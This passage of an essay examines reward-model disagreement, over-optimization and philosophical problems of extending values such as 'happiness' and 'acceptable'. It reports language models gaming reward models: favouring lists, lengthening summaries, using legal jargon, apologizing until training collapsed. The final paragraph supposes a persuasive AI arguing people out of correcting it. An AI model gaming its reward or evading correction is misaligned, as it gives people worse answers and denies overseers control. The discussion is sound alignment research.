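Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came much closer to testing cross-acceptability. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which set each model's starting parameters and the sample of text it saw. They then trained five reward models from each, all on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones predicted people's choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard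 deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Each reward model then selected the summary it scored highest from several new ones, and the other reward models scored that summary. The table gives the results for the largest models when the chooser and the scorer came from different language models. The fourth column, calculated from their scores, compares the scorer's measure of the improvement over a random summary with the chooser's.

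| Summaries to choose from | Chooser's score | Other models' score | Share of the gain confirmed | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | 100% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 76% | 78% |
| 8 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 76% | 50% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.35 | 76% | 26% |

Two reward models rarely gave their highest score to the same one of 64 summaries, but each scored the other's top choice far above a random summary. The share of the gain that also appeared in the other models' scores hardly changed as the search widened. Light-tailed scores with a correlation of about 0.76 would behave this way. In the heavy-tailed example, where the two scores had a correlation of 0.99, the benefit to the other candidate disappeared in a large search. But this experiment searched only 64 summaries, so it would probably have missed something that a single reward model wildly overrated if it appeared in only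 one summary in 100,000.

Reinforcement learning involved a much more intensive search and gave worse results. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to hold helpful conversations and used a separate, larger reward model to judge it. They varied the penalty for departing from the original language model, with a smaller penalty allowing stronger optimization.

| Objective | Judge's score, penalty 0.1 | Judge's score, penalty 0.025 |
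|---|---|---|
| One small reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Average of five small reward models | 1.51 | 1.22 |
| One large reward model | 1.59 | 2.32 |

Stronger optimization ruined the result with a single small reward model but improved it with a single large one. Averaging the five small models in the table, which came from different language models, prevented most of the damage. As reinforcement learning continued on the summaries, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the answers, especially when the penalty was low.

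Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. Using preferences from real people, they found that taking the lowest score was generally no better than taking the average. More importantly, they found errors that every member of an ensemble shared. In the training data for the assistant's reward models, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. When the objective was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid numerical errors.

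All five reward models scored these changes as improvements. A set of candidates can therefore pass the cross test and still give people something they don't want. If every candidate scores lists too highly, optimizing any one of them will produce a result that the others also score highly.

### More recent measurements

These reward models were small by current standards, but newer ones also disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that were built on the same language model and trained on the same data, and differed only in the final part that produces the score. The variance among their scores for a single answer still averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Some of this variance may be harmless, since adding the same number to all of a model's scores for a question doesn't change how it ranks the answers.

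*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing how different reward models and people rank the same miscellaneous things, such as bike lanes and sliced bread. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and people it was only 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Some difference was to be expected, because the people had seen pictures and could follow their personal tastes. But shared errors would also make the models agree more with one another than with people.

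Over-optimization also persists. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the standard finding by Gao and colleagues that, as a language model moves away from its starting point, the true score first rises, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then declines. Later researchers found a similar rise and fall with methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

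The effect of scale depends on which part of the system is larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger reward models lead to higher true scores. The size of the language model being optimized seems to matter little, but the study that found this compared only two sizes. In other settings, more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards. A pessimist could reasonably worry about systems whose abilities grow faster than the quality of their goals.

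A reward model that makes better predictions in ordinary tests doesn't necessarily provide a better goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason in writing before judging an answer consistently do better on validation tests than those that judge immediately, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when developers optimize a language model against these reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this can happen because optimization may lead the language model to answers that were rare or absent in the training data.

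Two recent cases show how quickly a system can exploit a poor candidate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model learned to answer legal questions from a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Its proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while its true reward stayed near zero. The proxy was useless but not harmful, since the answers got no worse. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologizing to raise its score, and training collapsed.

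Both cases have the same limitation as CoinRun, because nobody would endorse jargon or apologies as a reading of "a good answer". The cases show that strong optimization readily exposes the faults of a bad candidate. A supporter of the benign view can accept that and still expect good results from candidates that people endorse.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would begin with several candidate extensions that people had endorsed before seeing any results. For example, an assistant meant to make its users happy could aim either for pleasant conversations or for satisfaction with their lives. Researchers could describe both aims to a large group of people, keep them only if most of the group considered each a reasonable meaning of "happy", and check that both aims favoured the same answers in ordinary conversations. This screening would exclude "go right" and "use more jargon".

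The researchers would then train a separate system on each candidate and increase the optimization pressure in steps, well past the point where the systems behave in familiar ways. At each step, they would score every system's results by every candidate. They should set the threshold for "good enough" in advance, because otherwise they could place it just above or below whatever the systems achieved.

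A test of whether every extension is acceptable would have to look at the cross scores, which come from reward models the system was not trained on, and not only at the gap between scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a common measure of over-optimization, which is the score from the reward model that the system optimized minus the score from one kept out of training. In the experiment with Reddit summaries, this gap grew from 0.15 with two summaries to 0.53 with 64, while the score from the other reward models doubled. A growing gap can therefore accompany a result that is improving by every measure.

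Researchers also have to separate errors in learning a candidate from real differences between candidates, which they can do by training several reward models on each candidate. Suppose a system optimizes one model of pleasant conversation and scores 90 on it, 80 on other models of pleasant conversation, and 50 on models of satisfaction with life. The first 10 points of the drop come from exploiting that one model, and the other 30 reflect the difference between the candidates. Experiments with reward models have so far mostly measured the first kind of drop.

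Even that division would be unreliable if all the reward models overrated the same thing, as they did with lists. People should therefore judge the final results according to each reading, and their judgments should not be used in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly recommends that developers preserve evidence of quality that is independent of the score they optimize. Judging satisfaction with life this way would be slow and expensive, since researchers might have to follow users for months.

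Experimenters could also choose candidates that test the theory. In some pairs, the candidates should value the same goods in different proportions. For example, one might mostly value pleasant conversation and the other satisfaction. In other pairs, one candidate should leave out a good entirely. If diminishing returns protect people from moderate differences in weights, the first kind of pair should withstand much more pressure before failing than the second. If both kinds failed equally early, that would be evidence against the benign view even in the cases that suit it best.

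An assistant that only holds conversations can't remake a country, so good cross scores would support the benign view only at the levels of pressure the researchers had tried. After a bad cross score, the researchers would have to check that the system had found a result that was best by its own candidate. If it had stopped at a poor result, the bad score would reflect its training rather than the candidates.

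## Who judges acceptability, and what is lost between acceptable outcomes

Any test of whether a result is acceptable ends with somebody judging the result. This was easy for the imaginary countries, which had scores out of 100 and a threshold of 60. Real countries have no such scores. People also learned "good enough" from ordinary cases, just as they learned "happiness", so "good enough" may have several candidate extensions too.

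Armstrong recognises in the AXRP interview that the judgment of what counts as extending a concept "well" has to extrapolate too. This could start a regress. Suppose one person calls a country acceptable if its residents approve of it, and another calls it acceptable if people today would approve of it. These standards seldom lead to different judgments about familiar countries, since residents and outsiders both object to famine. But they may do so for a country that has taught its children to want exactly what it provides. To choose between the standards, we would have to decide which is the acceptable extension of "acceptable". That would take a third standard, which people could also extend in several ways.

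Armstrong makes a similar point about human feedback. Someone who already had the "real" human value function could easily tell when feedback was reliable, because reliable feedback would point towards it, but nobody has that function.

The regress matters only when reasonable standards lead to different judgments. Nobody needs a theory of acceptability to reject a world of constant torture, but disagreement is more likely when the outcome is unlike anything people have judged before.

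### Where the regress could stop

People could stop the regress by looking at the result each candidate would produce and vetoing the clear disasters. They wouldn't have to agree on what would be ideal. Carlsmith observes that people who can't agree on the best voting procedure may still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

A veto can only catch disasters that people recognise. In *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill argues that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid grave wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women. These wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. A Roman with a veto would presumably have rejected plague and famine but allowed slavery. Even a veto that catches 99 disasters out of 100 may fail against an optimizer, because the remaining disaster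 may still score higher than every harmless option.

People could instead judge new cases as they arrive. Each generation would then face situations only slightly stranger than the ones it grew up with. This is roughly how people extended equality before the law, and it takes less imagination than judging the distant future. But small changes can add up to a large one. If each generation tolerates losing 5% of what it inherited, about 36% is left after twenty generations and 10% after forty-five. Judging every change by the original standard would prevent this drift, but doing so in the past would also have prevented much of what we now call moral progress.

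The most ambitious proposal is to ask what people would say after ideal reflection. Armstrong prefers some version of this to asking them directly, but he lists several ways to do it. One could extend people's everyday preferences first and then fit them to their preferences about what to prefer, or start with their preferences about what to prefer and adjust the everyday ones to match. He says nobody knows which would work better, and some methods may fail immediately.

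### Idealizations that disagree

Many philosophers think that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. This was once Carlsmith's best guess, but he came to doubt that it can provide an authoritative standard, because someone has to say which idealized version counts.

Even giving the person all the relevant information may not be entirely neutral, because she might reach different conclusions if she learned the same facts in a different order. Facts alone also won't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. And a mind that knew everything might be very strange to her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of intricate patterns of light. This being can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, who would be inclined to create a world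 of happy puppies instead. Perhaps the larger mind sees something precious that he can't, or its values have gone wrong.

Another option is to idealize people in whatever way they now prefer. But people may be torn about how to reflect, and they may be wrong about it. Someone might choose a method that locked in her prejudices before she had learned much. If we reply that she wouldn't have chosen that method after proper reflection, we still have to say what proper reflection is. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting procedure by a vote held under the best procedure. It also isn't enough that the person a method produces would approve of it, since successful brainwashing would pass that test.

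Adding more checks doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten copies approve each step of their reasoning. We can still ask what a hundred copies would have said, or whether someone should have checked the second ten.

To illustrate how far people's conclusions could differ, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but they may not be after a hundred miles. If each person's reflection is a random walk, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. This model assumes that arguments don't pull people towards the same conclusions. If there are moral facts that careful thinkers tend to discover, the distance could shrink.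 But even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

Carlsmith thinks some indeterminacy may be tolerable. His possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but few of them would want to fill the universe with helium. He might reasonably prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection. This claim resembles Armstrong's family of adequate extensions, but is weaker than cross-acceptability. Each idealized self could improve on Carlsmith's unreflective choice and still create a world that the others thought a terrible waste.

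### Accepting a definition and accepting its results

People can accept a definition before anyone acts on it without accepting its results afterwards, and vice versa. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She doesn't want to become an egoist, but if she read it she would be glad that she had. She may call its effect brainwashing before she reads it, but she would call it insight afterwards.

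It is unclear which verdict to trust, because the novel changes the person who judges it, as Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions do. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could engineer their own and their children's preferences to make themselves and their children content with far worse circumstances than they could have had. Later approval is weak evidence even when nobody has manipulated it. Modern values partly formed modern people, for example, so it is unsurprising that they think those values better than the old ones.

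Getting used to a result can also make people harder to please. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who think one particular thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and notice what else is missing. A society could therefore reject a world its founders would have considered ideal, even if neither group misunderstood the facts.

The best judges might be people who know the results well but were not shaped by them. If Ms. Green's policies governed only one country, foreigners could visit and report back, but there would be no outsiders if her policies governed the whole world. People could study detailed forecasts before a system acted, but someone would have to decide what the forecasts should show. For example, a film of cheerful faces would not show whether the people in it felt anything.

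### When people differ

Even if everyone could give a clear verdict on whether an extension is acceptable, their verdicts would differ. The differences can be serious, as in Armstrong's example of whether human rights extend to fetuses and embryos.

Suppose two people agree that every human has a right to life and give that right the same weight, but only the first counts embryos as humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of abortions at over 70 million a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. The first person considers this a moral catastrophe, while the second would consider it a catastrophe if those abortions were prevented by force. More information about embryos may not resolve their disagreement, and adjusting the weights won't, because they disagree about who has the right. Whichever way a system extended "human", a great many people would find the result unacceptable.

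One response is to require that everybody accept the result. But if each of 300 groups had a 99% chance of accepting a particular future, and their verdicts were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance that all of them accepted it. The present world would certainly fail this test. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most religious views, sexual conservatism, environmentalism and socialism all imply that it is deeply flawed, though for different reasons. Requiring unanimous acceptance therefore gives little help in choosing between candidates, because the present world fails the test and no likely future could pass it.

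A majority vote is easier to satisfy, but it could impose a terrible result on the minority. It also requires a decision about who can vote. Digital minds with full voting rights might soon outnumber human voters, because their population could grow faster. A system that could create such minds could create voters who approved of whatever it had done.

Sometimes people can divide the world instead of agreeing about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and another that wants as much total welfare as possible. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect smaller gains from trade between groups that care about the same thing in slightly different ways. Two people who value worship but believe in different gods have less to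 offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Rival extensions of a single concept are often alike in this way, so their supporters may gain less from dividing the world. Division also fails when people care about what happens in the other group's share. For example, someone who thinks abortion kills a human being will object to it even in another galaxy.

### What can be lost above the threshold

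Even if everyone agreed that two candidates would both lead to acceptable results, one result might still be much better than the other. If a score of 60 is good enough, countries scoring 65 and 95 both pass, and if the scale has no upper limit, so does a country scoring 65,000.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that losses of this kind could be enormous. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, one in which things go exceptionally well, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3, for example, if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5, and ask whether that would include a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction, and animals suffer very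 little.

They conclude that it probably would not. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a society confined to the solar system misses almost all the possible value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of that value.

A future that used all its resources could still miss most of the possible value if a few uses are far better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is fairly weak evidence, since people's memories of intensity are unreliable and an intense experience need not be valuable. But the general point is plausible. Theories of wellbeing that emphasise pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as knowledge and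 friendship have similar practical implications today, because health and money help with all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the ways of extending our intuitions about wellbeing to mathematical functions that pass through the same points but take wildly different values elsewhere. A future full of friendship and achievement might satisfy someone who cares only about pleasure, and still contain a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure.

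One could object that value levels off, so that any very good future is nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that few versions of this view are so lenient:

- If value levels off for the universe as a whole, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can add only a little to a huge total. A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so value would still rise almost in proportion to the resources humanity uses.
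- If value levels off only for what humanity adds, and happiness and misery each have their own curve, a little misery can do great damage. Suppose one star system of happy people reaches half of the maximum value, and one of miserable people takes away just as much. A happy civilisation across 10²² stars would then lose half of the maximum because of misery around a single star.
- If the view subtracts misery from happiness before applying the curve, it is lenient. But suppose happiness and misery across millions of galaxies exactly cancel. Adding one happy star system would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

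These arguments all assume that any two futures are comparable and that their values obey the usual rules for gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold on every reasonable view. If nothing determines how much life satisfaction counts relative to positive emotion, there may be no fact about what fraction of the possible value a country achieves.

The gambles also give people a reason to doubt the scale. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would be horrified by anyone who took that gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that calling a gamble more valuable doesn't commit them to taking it, because they might still think it wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

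More generally, a defender of the benign view can say that a result doesn't have to be the best to be satisfactory, and that a good life isn't bad just because a better one was possible. MacAskill agrees that nobody has to maximize the good regardless of sacrifice or means.

This reply is convincing as a claim about what people must do, but something may still be lost. A traveller who is content with her hotel room would still accept a free upgrade. If one acceptable candidate leads to a much better result than another, with no extra risk or other drawback, anyone who agrees that it is better has a reason to choose it. Only someone who thinks that value stops increasing once a result is acceptable can be indifferent.

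MacAskill illustrates how much could be at stake by supposing that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the future after that would be 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The comparison depends mainly on the 10% figure, which is the kind of judgment that people may extend in different ways.

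### Choices that people can undo, and choices they can't

How much is lost also depends on how long the worse choice lasts. Suppose one acceptable candidate produces 60 points of value a year and another produces 100, and a government has chosen the first. If there is a 10% chance each year that people notice the mistake and switch, it lasts ten years on average and the total loss averages 400 points. If the chance is 0.1%, it lasts a thousand years on average and the loss averages 40,000 points. If nobody can ever switch, the loss keeps growing for as long as the country exists.

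An acceptable result that is permanent can do more harm than an unacceptable one that people can quickly correct. A country that spends one year at zero loses 100 points. A country stuck at 60 loses 40 points a year, so it has lost more by the end of its third year. This comparison assumes that people can correct the bad year, which is false if anyone dies because of it.

In the past, few choices were permanent, because rulers died, they couldn't fix their successors' values, and their institutions seldom carried out their wishes for long. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these limits by enforcing institutions indefinitely, and that people might also extend their own lives or design the next generation. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. A choice could have permanent effects even if society kept changing, for example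 by determining which country became dominant. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but his subjective estimate is that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century.

He therefore recommends aiming for a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In that state, many moral views would flourish and many futures would remain open. In an earlier book, which Stein reviews in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, MacAskill compared this to keeping molten glass from setting, because later generations may disagree with us and will probably have greater insight. A government that followed this advice could still act on one reading of "happiness", but it would avoid anything that prevented its successors from adopting the other.

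Keeping options open, however, can favor some groups and values over others. While one group deliberates, another may claim the resources or settle the question by force. People whose values give them reason to act immediately lose something by waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that values left free to change could gradually become worthless.

Even a reversible choice may last if nobody wants to reverse it. People notice famine and demand change, but the residents of a country at 60 may be content and never learn that 100 was possible. Losses above the threshold could therefore last longer than obvious failures.

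Correction also requires the AI system's cooperation. Researchers call a system **corrigible** if it lets people amend its goals when it has extended them badly. Armstrong suggests in the AXRP interview that corrigibility itself extends the familiar concept of a well-intentioned assistant to superhuman systems. A human assistant who disagrees with an instruction may argue for a while and then do as she is told. A much more persuasive system could argue until nobody wanted to correct it, and the ordinary concept of a good assistant leaves it unclear whether that would count as accepting correction.
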